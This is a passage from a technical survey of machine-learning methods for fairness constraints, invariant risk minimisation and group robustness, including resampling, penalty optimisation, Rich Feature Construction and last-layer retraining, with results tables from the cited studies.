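Networks trained without the constraint come closest to satisfying it automatically on COMPAS, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. The constraint limits how far each group's rate of positive predictions, among people who did reoffend, may exceed the overall rate. An unconstrained network violated this limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 on the test data. Enforcing the constraint on the training data changed little, because there was almost no violation to correct, while enforcing it on separate data nearly eliminated the test violation.

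Test error rose on three of the four datasets. Part of the increase probably comes from fitting the model to half as much data. On COMPAS, training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while test error rose, as one would expect with a smaller training set.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and the method may not work as well for much larger ones. A multiplier affects the model only through a penalty computed on the first half. If a network fits every example there, the penalties for equal error rates are zero, and a larger multiplier changes nothing. The theory has the same limitation. It guarantees that the violations on the second half will be close to the true ones for a model of any size, but it guarantees that they will be small only if the model's training losses carry over to new data.

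### Fairness constraints in deep networks

Cherepanova and colleagues tested constraints on networks of a practical size. Their first task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert, which has more than 220,000 images. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

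| Penalty on the training data | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Independence | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The training gap was only 0.002 without a penalty, so the penalties had little to correct. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the test gaps that constraints can make a network less fair. However, the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them of women. If 15 of these women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 for women would have a standard error of about 0.07. The average gap also ignores which sex has the higher AUC, so noise alone makes it positive. The four models' gaps barely differ on the validation set, which has about 45,000 images and was also new to them. This is better evidence that the penalties had little effect than that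 they did harm.

Applying the penalties to the validation images instead did not help either. The validation gap was then between 0.008 and 0.010, slightly larger than with no penalty. Overfitting to the validation set cannot explain this, because the gap was measured on the same images the penalties were applied to. Cherepanova and colleagues also suggest that the penalties are poor substitutes for equalising AUC, since two groups can have the same average loss but different AUCs.

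Their face-recognition experiments are stronger evidence of overfitting. A penalty on the difference in loss between men and women narrowed the accuracy gap on the training photographs but not on new ones. The gap on validation photographs was no smaller when they kept the final classifier, which face-recognition systems discard after training so that they can compare features instead. Discarding the classifier therefore does not seem to explain the failure.

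A related experiment used a training loss that required a wider separation between different women's faces. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on 9,177 photographs of people the network had never seen. Because of such results, *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposed imposing fairness constraints only on the last layer.

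### Overfitting in invariant risk minimisation

Lin and colleagues found that invariance penalties work less well with small datasets and overparameterised models, where Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped invariance might help. They trained networks on Colored MNIST by plain ERM while tracking a related invariance penalty, the variance of the loss across environments. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell to about zero as they memorised the training data. At that point, 60–70% of their test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

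They then trained with invariance penalties on random subsets of the data. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian version | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

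The last column shows that 5,000 images are enough to learn the digits fairly well, so IRMv1's accuracy collapses mostly because it fails to remove the reliance on colour. Increasing model size also lowers accuracy. With 10,000 images and the variance penalty, widening the network from 64 to 1,024 units lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%.

Regularisation did not fix this. Without an ℓ2 penalty, IRMv1 reached 95.2% training accuracy on 10,000 images. Colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time on average, so a classifier that memorised nothing could reach only about 85%. The network had therefore memorised many of the wrong labels. A stronger ℓ2 penalty and early stopping lowered training accuracy to 63.6%, but test accuracy rose only to 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

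The Bayesian version replaces the single classifier on the network's features with a probability distribution over plausible classifiers. It estimates one distribution from all the data and one from each environment, and penalises the features if an environment's own distribution explains its data better than the shared one does. The penalty is harder to satisfy by memorisation, because the distribution includes classifiers that do not fit the sample perfectly. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty goes to zero with enough data if the features contain nothing spurious, but they do not prove the converse, that a zero penalty rules out spurious features. On a harder dataset of object photographs paired with digits, where the digits are the spurious feature, the Bayesian version reached 59.3%, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for training without the spurious feature.

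*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 overfits when there are few training environments and does not reliably achieve invariance. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training distributions to imitate a more varied set of environments. A smaller network would also overfit less, but Zhou, Lin and colleagues point out in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) that large networks are easier to train.

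### When the constraint itself is wrong

When a constraint holds on fresh data from the training distribution but the model still does badly on the target distribution, the constraint is probably wrong or incomplete.

Face features that do not reveal a person's sex can still work better for one sex than the other, as an experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues illustrates. They trained a network to remove information about sex from face features while a second network tried to predict sex from them. On test images, the second network's accuracy fell from 97% to what it would get by giving every face the same answer. Yet when the removal altered women's features, the gap between men's and women's recognition accuracy grew from 4.6 to 8.4 points. When it altered men's features, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell for both sexes.

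Veitch and colleagues show that the right independence constraint depends on how the data arose. Their aim is a model whose prediction would stay the same if only the attribute changed. They derive what such a model must satisfy in two situations:

- If the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of the attribute given the label. In Waterbirds, the species determines what the bird looks like. Among waterbirds, appearance has nothing to do with the background, but across all birds the two are related, because most waterbirds are on water.
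- If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, the prediction must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label.

In their example of the second situation, a model predicts from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. Suppose that books attract both more positive reviews and more helpful votes, and that writing quality is independent of sentiment. The predictions of a model that uses only writing quality are then independent of sentiment overall. But among reviews with many votes, a negative one is less likely to be about a book, so its votes are more likely to reflect good writing. Quality and sentiment are therefore related given the label, and the conditional penalty would push the model away from the feature it should use.

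If the link between the attribute and the label comes instead from how the examples were selected, the conditional constraint can be the right one even when the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues prove this assuming the link is purely spurious. They also stress that these constraints are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy the right one and still respond to the attribute.

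*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) argues that when the label causes the input, independence given the label is the right constraint for several sources of bias, including common causes and selective sampling. It enforces the constraint with a penalty based on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, and reports results that match or beat existing methods on six datasets. The theory requires every attribute value to occur with every label, because if a dataset has no waterbirds on land, for example, we cannot tell from it whether the bird or the background matters. The theory also describes whole distributions, so it does not rule out a network that satisfies the constraint by memorising the training set.

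Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all the kinds of shift they consider. They also compare constraints on small NORB, a set of toy photographs in which the lighting was correlated with the type of toy. The label influences the lighting, and different environments contain different toys, so their theory requires independence from lighting given both the label and the environment.

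| Constraint on lighting | Accuracy in the unseen environment |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independence | 72.7% |
| Independence given the environment | 76.2% |
| Independence given the label | 79.7% |
| Independence given both | 85.4% |

The predicted constraint did best, but even the wrong ones beat ERM. This may be because Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using validation data from the test distribution, which let them keep λ small when a constraint hurt accuracy. Without such data, a wrong constraint is riskier. As λ increased, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40%, far worse than with no constraint.

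## Weighted and penalised objectives that are hard to optimise

A corrected objective can also stay high even on the training data, because gradient descent fails to find parameters that would lower it. Large weights make this more likely by adding noise to every training step. Strong penalties can require very small steps or leave training stuck in a poor solution.

### Noisy gradients from rare groups

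Neural networks train on small random batches, so each step follows an estimate of the gradient. Weighting the four Waterbirds groups equally gives waterbirds on land a quarter of the total weight, but a random batch of 128 images usually contains only a few of them, and some batches contain none. Each of these images has a weight of 21.4, which is 17% of an average batch's total weight, so four make up 67%. The group's share therefore averages 25% across batches, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

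Resampling avoids most of this noise by drawing each image with probability proportional to its weight and then weighting all images in the batch equally. A batch of 128 then contains about 32 waterbirds on land, and the standard deviation of their share falls to about 4 percentage points. Drawing exactly 32 images from each group would remove the remaining variation.

Noise does more harm in a penalty that squares the difference between two group averages, because squared noise doesn't cancel out on average and so biases the penalty upward. Suppose a batch contains 2 waterbirds on land and 28 on water, and the model's outputs have the same true average on both backgrounds and a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared difference between the batch averages is then 1/2 + 1/28, or about 0.54, even though the constraint holds exactly. Training can lower this value only by making the outputs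 vary less across all waterbirds, which the constraint does not require.

### Why resampling and reweighting behave differently

Resampling and reweighting have the same expected gradient. Suppose group i has a share aᵢ of the target and fᵢ of the training data, and its examples have gradient gᵢ. Both methods average to a₁g₁ + a₂g₂, but the average squares of their single-example gradients differ:

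a₁g₁² + a₂g₂² for resampling,
(a₁/f₁)·a₁g₁² + (a₂/f₂)·a₂g₂² for reweighting.

Reweighting multiplies each group's term in the objective by its importance weight. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates the effect on training with an example that has one parameter, θ. Group 1's loss has a valley at θ = −1 and is flat for positive θ, while group 2's loss has a valley at θ = 1 and is flat for negative θ. Group 2 makes up 60% of the target but only 10% of the training data, so its weight is 6, and the reweighted objective is lower in the valley at θ = 1 than in the one at θ = −1.

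Near θ = 1, only group 2's examples produce a gradient. Under resampling, they are drawn 60% of the time, and each multiplies θ − 1 by 1 − η, where η is the step size. Under reweighting, they are drawn 10% of the time, and each multiplies θ − 1 by 1 − 6η. With η = 0.5, a reweighted step on one of these examples overshoots θ = 1 and doubles the distance from it. The expected squared distance therefore grows by 30% per step under reweighting but shrinks by 45% under resampling.

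The largest stable step size in this example is 2 for resampling and 2 divided by the weight for reweighting. Reweighting therefore needs a step size below 1/3 in the deeper valley, but is stable up to 4.5 in the shallower one, where the weight is 0.44. As a result, reweighted training can leave the better solution and settle in the worse one, as it did within a few steps in a simulation with step size η = 0.5.

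Smaller steps may not keep a reweighted run in the better valley. An and colleagues repeated the simulation with V-shaped valleys and η = 0.12, and the reweighted run still moved to the worse one. The variance of the gradient was about 180 times as high around the better valley, so noise pushed the parameter out of it more easily. Their theory covers the one-parameter case and some special cases with more parameters, and they describe the general case as an open problem.

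They also compared resampling and reweighting on real data. One task was to predict which bank customers would take up a savings product, where "no" was 7.9 times as common as "yes". After five epochs with Adam, resampling had an average training loss of 0.260 and a test AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.283 and 0.931 for reweighting. However, oversampling the rare class until the classes are equal makes each epoch almost 1.8 times as long, so extra training may explain part of the gap. In a house-price task, resampling lowered the mean squared error by 12–15% compared with reweighting.

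LaBonte and colleagues found no such advantage with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed about as much with upsampling as with upweighting. The class ratios were 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1, so milder imbalance does not explain the different result. The length of training might explain it, because by the end of these long runs both methods had solved the optimisation problem and were overfitting. Upsampling makes the gradient less noisy, but it still repeats the same few examples.

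### Penalties that force small steps

A large penalty makes optimisation difficult even without noise. Suppose the objective is ½u² + λ·½v², where the loss depends only on the parameter u and the penalty only on the parameter v. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies u by 1 − η and v by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is more than 2, v overshoots further every time and training diverges. With λ = 10,000, the step size has to stay below 0.0002. A step size of 0.0001 brings v to zero in one step, but u then takes about 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

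Engineers call such a problem stiff. Dividing the whole objective by λ does not help, because it also shrinks the loss by that factor. Adam could give u and v different step sizes, but in a real network the steep and shallow directions rarely line up with individual parameters.

Divergence is easy to recognise. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) report that the loss stopped being a valid number early in training for many settings of invariant risk minimisation. They do not identify the cause, but overly large optimisation steps are a likely one.

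### The optimisation-generalisation dilemma

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, argue that penalties meant to make models work across environments are both too strong to optimise reliably and too weak to enforce their constraints. Weakening the penalty is therefore not a simple fix for the optimisation problem.

One study tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test environment. Each network was trained with ERM for 0 to 250 epochs, then with the penalised method. The study used test accuracy to choose the stopping point and the best of five penalty weights, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 for most methods. Even with this advantage, all nine methods failed from a random start. ERM pretraining helped, but the right amount varied between methods, and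 too much could lower accuracy by over 20 points.

Overfitting late in training cannot explain these results, because training was stopped at the best available point. Test accuracy alone does not prove that optimisation failed, but the shape of the penalties suggests why it might have. Zhang and colleagues mapped three penalties for a problem with two features and found that all three were low when the network's outputs were near zero, as they are when training starts from random weights.

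The IRMv1 penalty shows how this traps training. Take a model for Colored MNIST that outputs d times the digit feature, coded as ±1. Under squared loss, the objective over the two training environments is

2(1 − d + d²) + 8λ·d²(d − 0.5)².

The penalty is zero both at d = 0.5, the desired solution, and at d = 0, where the model outputs nothing. With λ = 10,000, the penalty rises to about 312 halfway between them, while moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss by only 0.5. Gradient descent starting at d = 0 therefore stalls at d = 0.00005. For any λ above 8, it stalls before reaching 0.5. But the digit model has a lower objective than the best colour-only model only if λ is above about 12.5. In this example, no fixed λ is both low enough to train from d = 0 and high enough to favour the digit model.

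Pretraining by ERM moves the outputs away from zero, but it also teaches the network to rely on colour. In the maps by Zhang and colleagues, the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often goes uphill or along a narrow ravine. They conclude that the effect of pretraining length is essentially unpredictable.

To test whether the penalties were too weak, Zhang and colleagues started from a network trained on images without the colour and used the largest penalty weight in the range. Test accuracy fell for six methods as the networks began to use colour again. Training started from the right solution and moved away from it, so a better optimiser would not have prevented this. Either the penalties were too weak or, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest, the constraints themselves permit solutions that use colour.

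A stronger penalty can do harm even when the optimiser minimises the objective well. *DivIL* (2025) describes "over-invariance", in which a model keeps only some of the invariant features. These may be enough to predict the label in the training environments but not in the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists collapse onto invariant but uninformative features and poor optimisation of the constrained problem as separate failures.

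### Rich Feature Construction

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give the penalised method a network that already computes many useful features. Rich Feature Construction (RFC) builds this network as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM, stopping before it overfits, and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from scratch to minimise the higher of the two groups' average losses. The features of the earlier network fail on one group, so the new network has to find others.
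3. Divide the examples again according to the new network's mistakes, add these groups to the existing ones, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train one final network with a separate linear output for each earlier network, so that each output reproduces the predictions of one of them. The shared layers then have to contain the features from every round.
5. Start the penalised method from these shared layers, either updating them or keeping them frozen and training only a classifier on top.

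On Colored MNIST, a first network that uses colour is right for about 85% of the training images. Splitting the images by whether this network is right gives one group in which colour always predicts the label and another in which it never does. The digit agrees with 75% of the labels in both groups, so a second network that minimises the worse group's loss should use the digit instead. Training of the first network must stop early, because a network that memorised every label would make no errors and leave the second group empty.

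The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST after two rounds. Training without colour gives 72.1%.

| Method | What it penalises | Random start | ERM pretraining | RFC | RFC, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Gains from rescaling the outputs in one environment | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| vREx | Variance of the loss across environments | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | Differences in gradient variance between environments | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
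| IGA | Differences in gradients between environments | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | Large scores | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| CLOvE | Poorly calibrated probabilities | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | Nothing | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

RFC improves little on well-tuned pretraining for IRMv1, vREx and Fishr, but it removes the need to guess the pretraining length. The last row shows that even with good features, a classifier trained without a penalty still relies on colour in this dataset.

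The results were quite different on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled by whether they contain a tumour. Three hospitals supplied the training images and a fourth supplied the test images. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals, ERM reached 66.6% and the pretrained penalty methods reached between 68.6% and 71.7%, with standard deviations of about 7 to 10 points. With frozen RFC features, ERM reached 78.2% and the penalty methods 77.8% to 78.0%, with standard deviations below 3 points. The penalties didn't improve on ERM when both used RFC features, so the gain came from the features and not from easier optimisation of the penalty.

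The number of rounds is a new setting to tune. A third round on Camelyon17 found weaker features and lowered accuracy to about 73%.

### Schedules, multipliers and projections

A penalty schedule keeps λ at or near zero early in training and raises it later. ERM pretraining is the simplest case. A schedule keeps the model from getting stuck near zero, but it requires choosing when to raise λ and how far.

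Lagrangian methods adjust λ automatically, as the two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues does. If g is the quantity to constrain and ε is the highest value allowed, each step changes the multiplier to

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ·(g − ε)),

where η_λ is a step size, so λ also falls again once there is room to spare. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this should replace fixed penalties when a requirement is not negotiable.

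For some constrained problems, no fixed penalty gives the right answer. One example is minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5. The solution is π/6, but the penalised objective cos(x) + c·sin(x) is lowest at π/2 if the penalty weight c is below 1 and at 0 if c is above 1, so no value of c gives π/6. More generally, a fixed weighted sum of two objectives can miss solutions where the curve of best trade-offs between them is not convex. This can happen in neural networks because their objectives are not convex.

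In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. The Lagrangian method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The paper notes that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. A single Lagrangian run took about 5% longer than a run with a fixed penalty.

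Multipliers have optimisation problems of their own. Noisy batches make them fluctuate, and the model and multiplier can oscillate without settling, as they do in the cosine example unless one damps the multiplier's updates.

Some constraints can be enforced exactly, without a penalty. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, limit how far each layer's parameters can move from their pretrained values. When an update exceeds the limit, they scale the layer's total change from those values back to the allowed distance. In their experiments, this worked better than penalising the distance. But the method relies on a simple formula for the nearest allowed parameters, and no such formula exists for a constraint on a deep network's outputs across groups.

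### Treating the loss and penalties as separate objectives

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) attributes poor results to both the choice of penalty and how it is combined with the loss. IRMv1 is already a compromise, because it replaces a bilevel problem, which *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) calls challenging, with a check on rescaling the outputs.

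The wrong model can pass that check even with unlimited data. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work, the core feature differs from the label 10% of the time in both training environments, while the spurious feature differs from it 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other. A model that uses the spurious feature passes the check and has a lower average loss than the invariant model, so no value of λ makes the invariant model the best. Chen and colleagues therefore add the vREx penalty on the variance of the loss across environments, and prove that the two penalties together identify the invariant predictors in this family of examples.

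Balancing two penalties against the loss is harder than balancing one. PAIR looks for a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other model improves one objective without worsening another. It starts with ordinary ERM, then recalculates the weights of the loss and the two penalties at every step, moving towards a point where each objective, multiplied by a chosen preference, has the same value. The usual preferences are 1 for the loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance penalty, so with a loss of 0.5, the target for the IRMv1 penalty is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. To save time, PAIR can calculate the weights from the last layer's gradients alone.

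On Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for the same two penalties with fixed weights and 68.6% for the variance penalty alone. On a modified version designed to make IRMv1 fail, the accuracies were 83.7%, 81.6% and 82.9%, respectively. PAIR beat the variance penalty alone by about as much as results vary between runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAIR on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts. PAIR had the best average rank among nine methods, at 2.2, compared with 4.0 for fixed weights and 4.5 for ERM. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% with PAIR, 74.3% with fixed weights and 56.0% with ERM, so the choice of penalties mattered far more than the adaptive weights. ERM did better than PAIR on two of the six datasets.

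### Telling underfitting from other failures

A low score in a new environment can mean that training failed or that the model learned something that does not transfer. Galstyan and colleagues distinguish these causes by freezing a trained network's features and fitting new linear classifiers to them. The new classifiers use labels from the unseen environment, so this method can only diagnose a model that has already been trained. The table illustrates their four error rates with two invented models that have the same final error.

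| Error rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments, trained classifier | 5% | 25% |
| Unseen environment, classifier refitted to that environment | 12% | 27% |
| Unseen environment, classifier refitted to all environments | 15% | 28% |
| Unseen environment, trained classifier | 30% | 30% |

The top row measures underfitting. The increase from each row to the next measures another fault:

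- **Inseparability:** the features do not distinguish the classes in the unseen environment.
- **Misalignment:** the features distinguish the classes in every environment, but no single classifier works for all of them.
- **Classifier non-invariance:** a classifier that works everywhere exists, but training chose a different one.

Model B mostly underfits, at 25 of its 30 points. Half of Model A's error comes from the choice of classifier.

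Underfitting can occur without an optimisation failure, because even the best achievable model may fit badly. Galstyan and colleagues measure underfitting on held-out examples from the training environments, so their measure also includes ordinary overfitting. To test for an optimisation failure, one can calculate the full penalised objective on the same training data for a known good solution, such as a network trained without the spurious feature. If the value is lower than the one training reached, optimisation has failed, but if it is higher, the good solution does not minimise the objective.

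Galstyan and colleagues applied their decomposition to a version of Colored MNIST with three digits and five environments. Most methods fitted the training environments almost perfectly but had error rates above 80% in the unseen one, mainly because of misalignment and the choice of classifier. A method that penalises dependence between features and environments lowered the error to 9% when the penalty was suitably strong. A stronger penalty made the features collapse, and the model underfitted. With a penalty a tenth of the suitable strength, the total error stayed above 70% throughout training, but its cause changed from underfitting to the other three faults.

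On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the models that performed well. Galstyan and colleagues took frozen features from a network pretrained without labels on ordinary photographs, and trained only a linear classifier on them by ERM. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network also had a different architecture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to freezing the features alone. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation on the same frozen features gave errors of 7.8% and 8.1%, no better than ERM.

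## Two-stage methods and the argument for them

Two-stage methods train a large network in the ordinary way, then apply the weights or the constraint only to a small model that uses the network's output. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Train a large network by ERM, or take one that somebody else has trained.
2. Freeze its parameters and remove its final layer. For each input, the remaining layers compute a list of numbers, the features. ResNet-50, the image network in many of these experiments, computes 2,048 of them.
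3. Compute the features of every example in a suitable dataset, such as held-out data with labelled groups, and store them.
4. Fit a small model to the stored features, with the desired weights, group balance or constraint.

The small model is usually linear. If z(x) is the list of features for input x, the model's score is θ·z(x) + b, and the last step minimises

(1/m) Σ wᵢ · ℓ(θ·z(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ · Ω(θ, b)

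over m examples with weights wᵢ. The loss, weights and penalty can be the same as in one-stage training, but θ and b are the only parameters that change.

### Separating features from classifier in long-tailed recognition

An influential early two-stage method dealt with rare classes instead of rare groups. In long-tailed recognition, a few classes have many training images and most have few, but the test set has the same number of images from each class. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked whether balancing the classes helps by improving a network's features or only by moving the boundaries between classes.

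They used ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. In their two-stage method, they trained a network for 90 epochs with ordinary sampling, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer from scratch for 10 epochs, sampling every class equally often. The table gives test accuracy by the number of training images per class.

| Training | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
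|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, balanced classes | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole network, gradual change to balanced classes | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Two stages, retraining the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Two stages, retraining only the last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

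Retraining only the last layer was best overall, although retraining the whole network at a tenth of the learning rate came close, at 48.8%. Ordinary sampling in the first stage also produced better features than balanced sampling did. Balancing classes throughout training therefore seems to improve the classifier but worsen the features.

Kang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the last layer, which has one parameter vector for each class. The vectors for common classes were longer, which raised those classes' scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length gave 49.4% accuracy without retraining.

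The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) credits this work with introducing two-stage training to the field. However, later work cited in *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) found a mismatch between the frozen features and the retrained classifier, and reduced it by adjusting batch normalisation.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Rescaling each class's scores cannot stop a classifier from relying on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, therefore balanced groups instead of classes. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows on Waterbirds:

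1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train it further on the Waterbirds training set by ERM, without weights, group labels or early stopping.
2. Compute the features of the validation images, which the network did not see in training, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others.
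4. Fit a logistic regression to these images with an L1 penalty, λ Σ |θⱼ|.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the ten sets of parameters.

The L1 penalty sets many parameters to exactly zero, so the classifier ignores the corresponding features. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because a balanced selection from Waterbirds has only about 500 images for 2,048 features. The penalty's strength is the only setting DFR tunes. They fitted the classifier to half of the validation data, picked the strength with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted it on all the validation data.

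Averaging several fits partly compensates for the discarded data. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images but only 182 blond men, so each balanced selection contains 728 images. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the parameters is equivalent to averaging the models' scores. A single fit on CelebA reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, and an average of three reached 88.6%. But every selection includes the same 182 blond men, so averaging cannot reduce the error from having so few of them.

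The table compares DFR with ERM, group DRO and Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a labelled validation set to guess the groups of the training examples. Each pair of figures gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by the training set's mix of groups.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Spread Spurious Attribute | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels needed | None | Training and validation | Validation | Validation |
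| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 89.0% / 92.2% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 89.8% / 92.8% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 76.6% / 79.9% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 69.9% / 88.2% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and is three points behind on MultiNLI. Its result on CelebA is more impressive than its result on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the validation set gives DFR about 125 images from each group, more than twice the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. On CelebA, DFR retrains its last layer on balanced data with only 182 images of blond men, while group DRO trains on 1,387, yet their worst-group accuracies differ by only 0.6 points.

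Kirichenko and colleagues also adapted two of Kang and colleagues' methods. Learning one scaling factor per class gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.0% on Waterbirds, far below ERM. Retraining the last layer on class-balanced training data gave 74.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as ERM, and 52.9% on CelebA, six points above ERM.

DFR was much less sensitive than ERM to first-stage settings. Over eight combinations of these settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with ERM and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. This is a practical advantage over upsampling and group DRO, which depend heavily on early stopping or strong regularisation.

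### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also changed what an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 relied on, again by retraining only its last layer. One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. With a last layer fitted to ordinary images, the model was 92% accurate on objects against a black background but only 86% accurate on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. After they fitted a new last layer to images with random backgrounds, changing the background left the prediction unchanged for 92.4% of images, up from 87.5%. The model assigned 11.2% of mixed images to the background's class instead of the object's, down from 14.8%.

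The other test concerned texture. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. Stylised ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which image processing has removed the original textures. The table compares retraining the last layer on these images with training the whole network on them. The corrupted images are photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults.

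| Parameters trained | Images | Decisions based on shape | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Last layer | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone increased shape-based decisions by only about a fifth as much as full training did. With both kinds of image, the increase was about two-thirds as large as with full training, but accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full training. Reweighting existing features has a limited effect when the task requires features that the network represents poorly.

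### Cost and group labels

The second stage takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues computed the features of 1.2 million stylised images in a single pass through the network, then fitted a last layer to them in minutes on one GPU. At four bytes per number, those features take up about 10 gigabytes. By contrast, group DRO requires training the whole network again for every new setting.

In CelebA, DFR needs group labels only for the 19,867 validation images, whereas group DRO uses those labels for tuning and also needs labels for all 162,770 training images. Even labelling the validation set may be too much in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe DFR as fast and easy to implement, but they tested it with scarce data and a validation set that had the same strong spurious correlation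 as the training set. There were too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. Under these conditions, methods that correct a model using explanations of its decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO.

Some two-stage methods do without group labels when fitting the last layer. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, retrains the last layer on held-out data with weights proportional to

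e^(−γp) / n_y.

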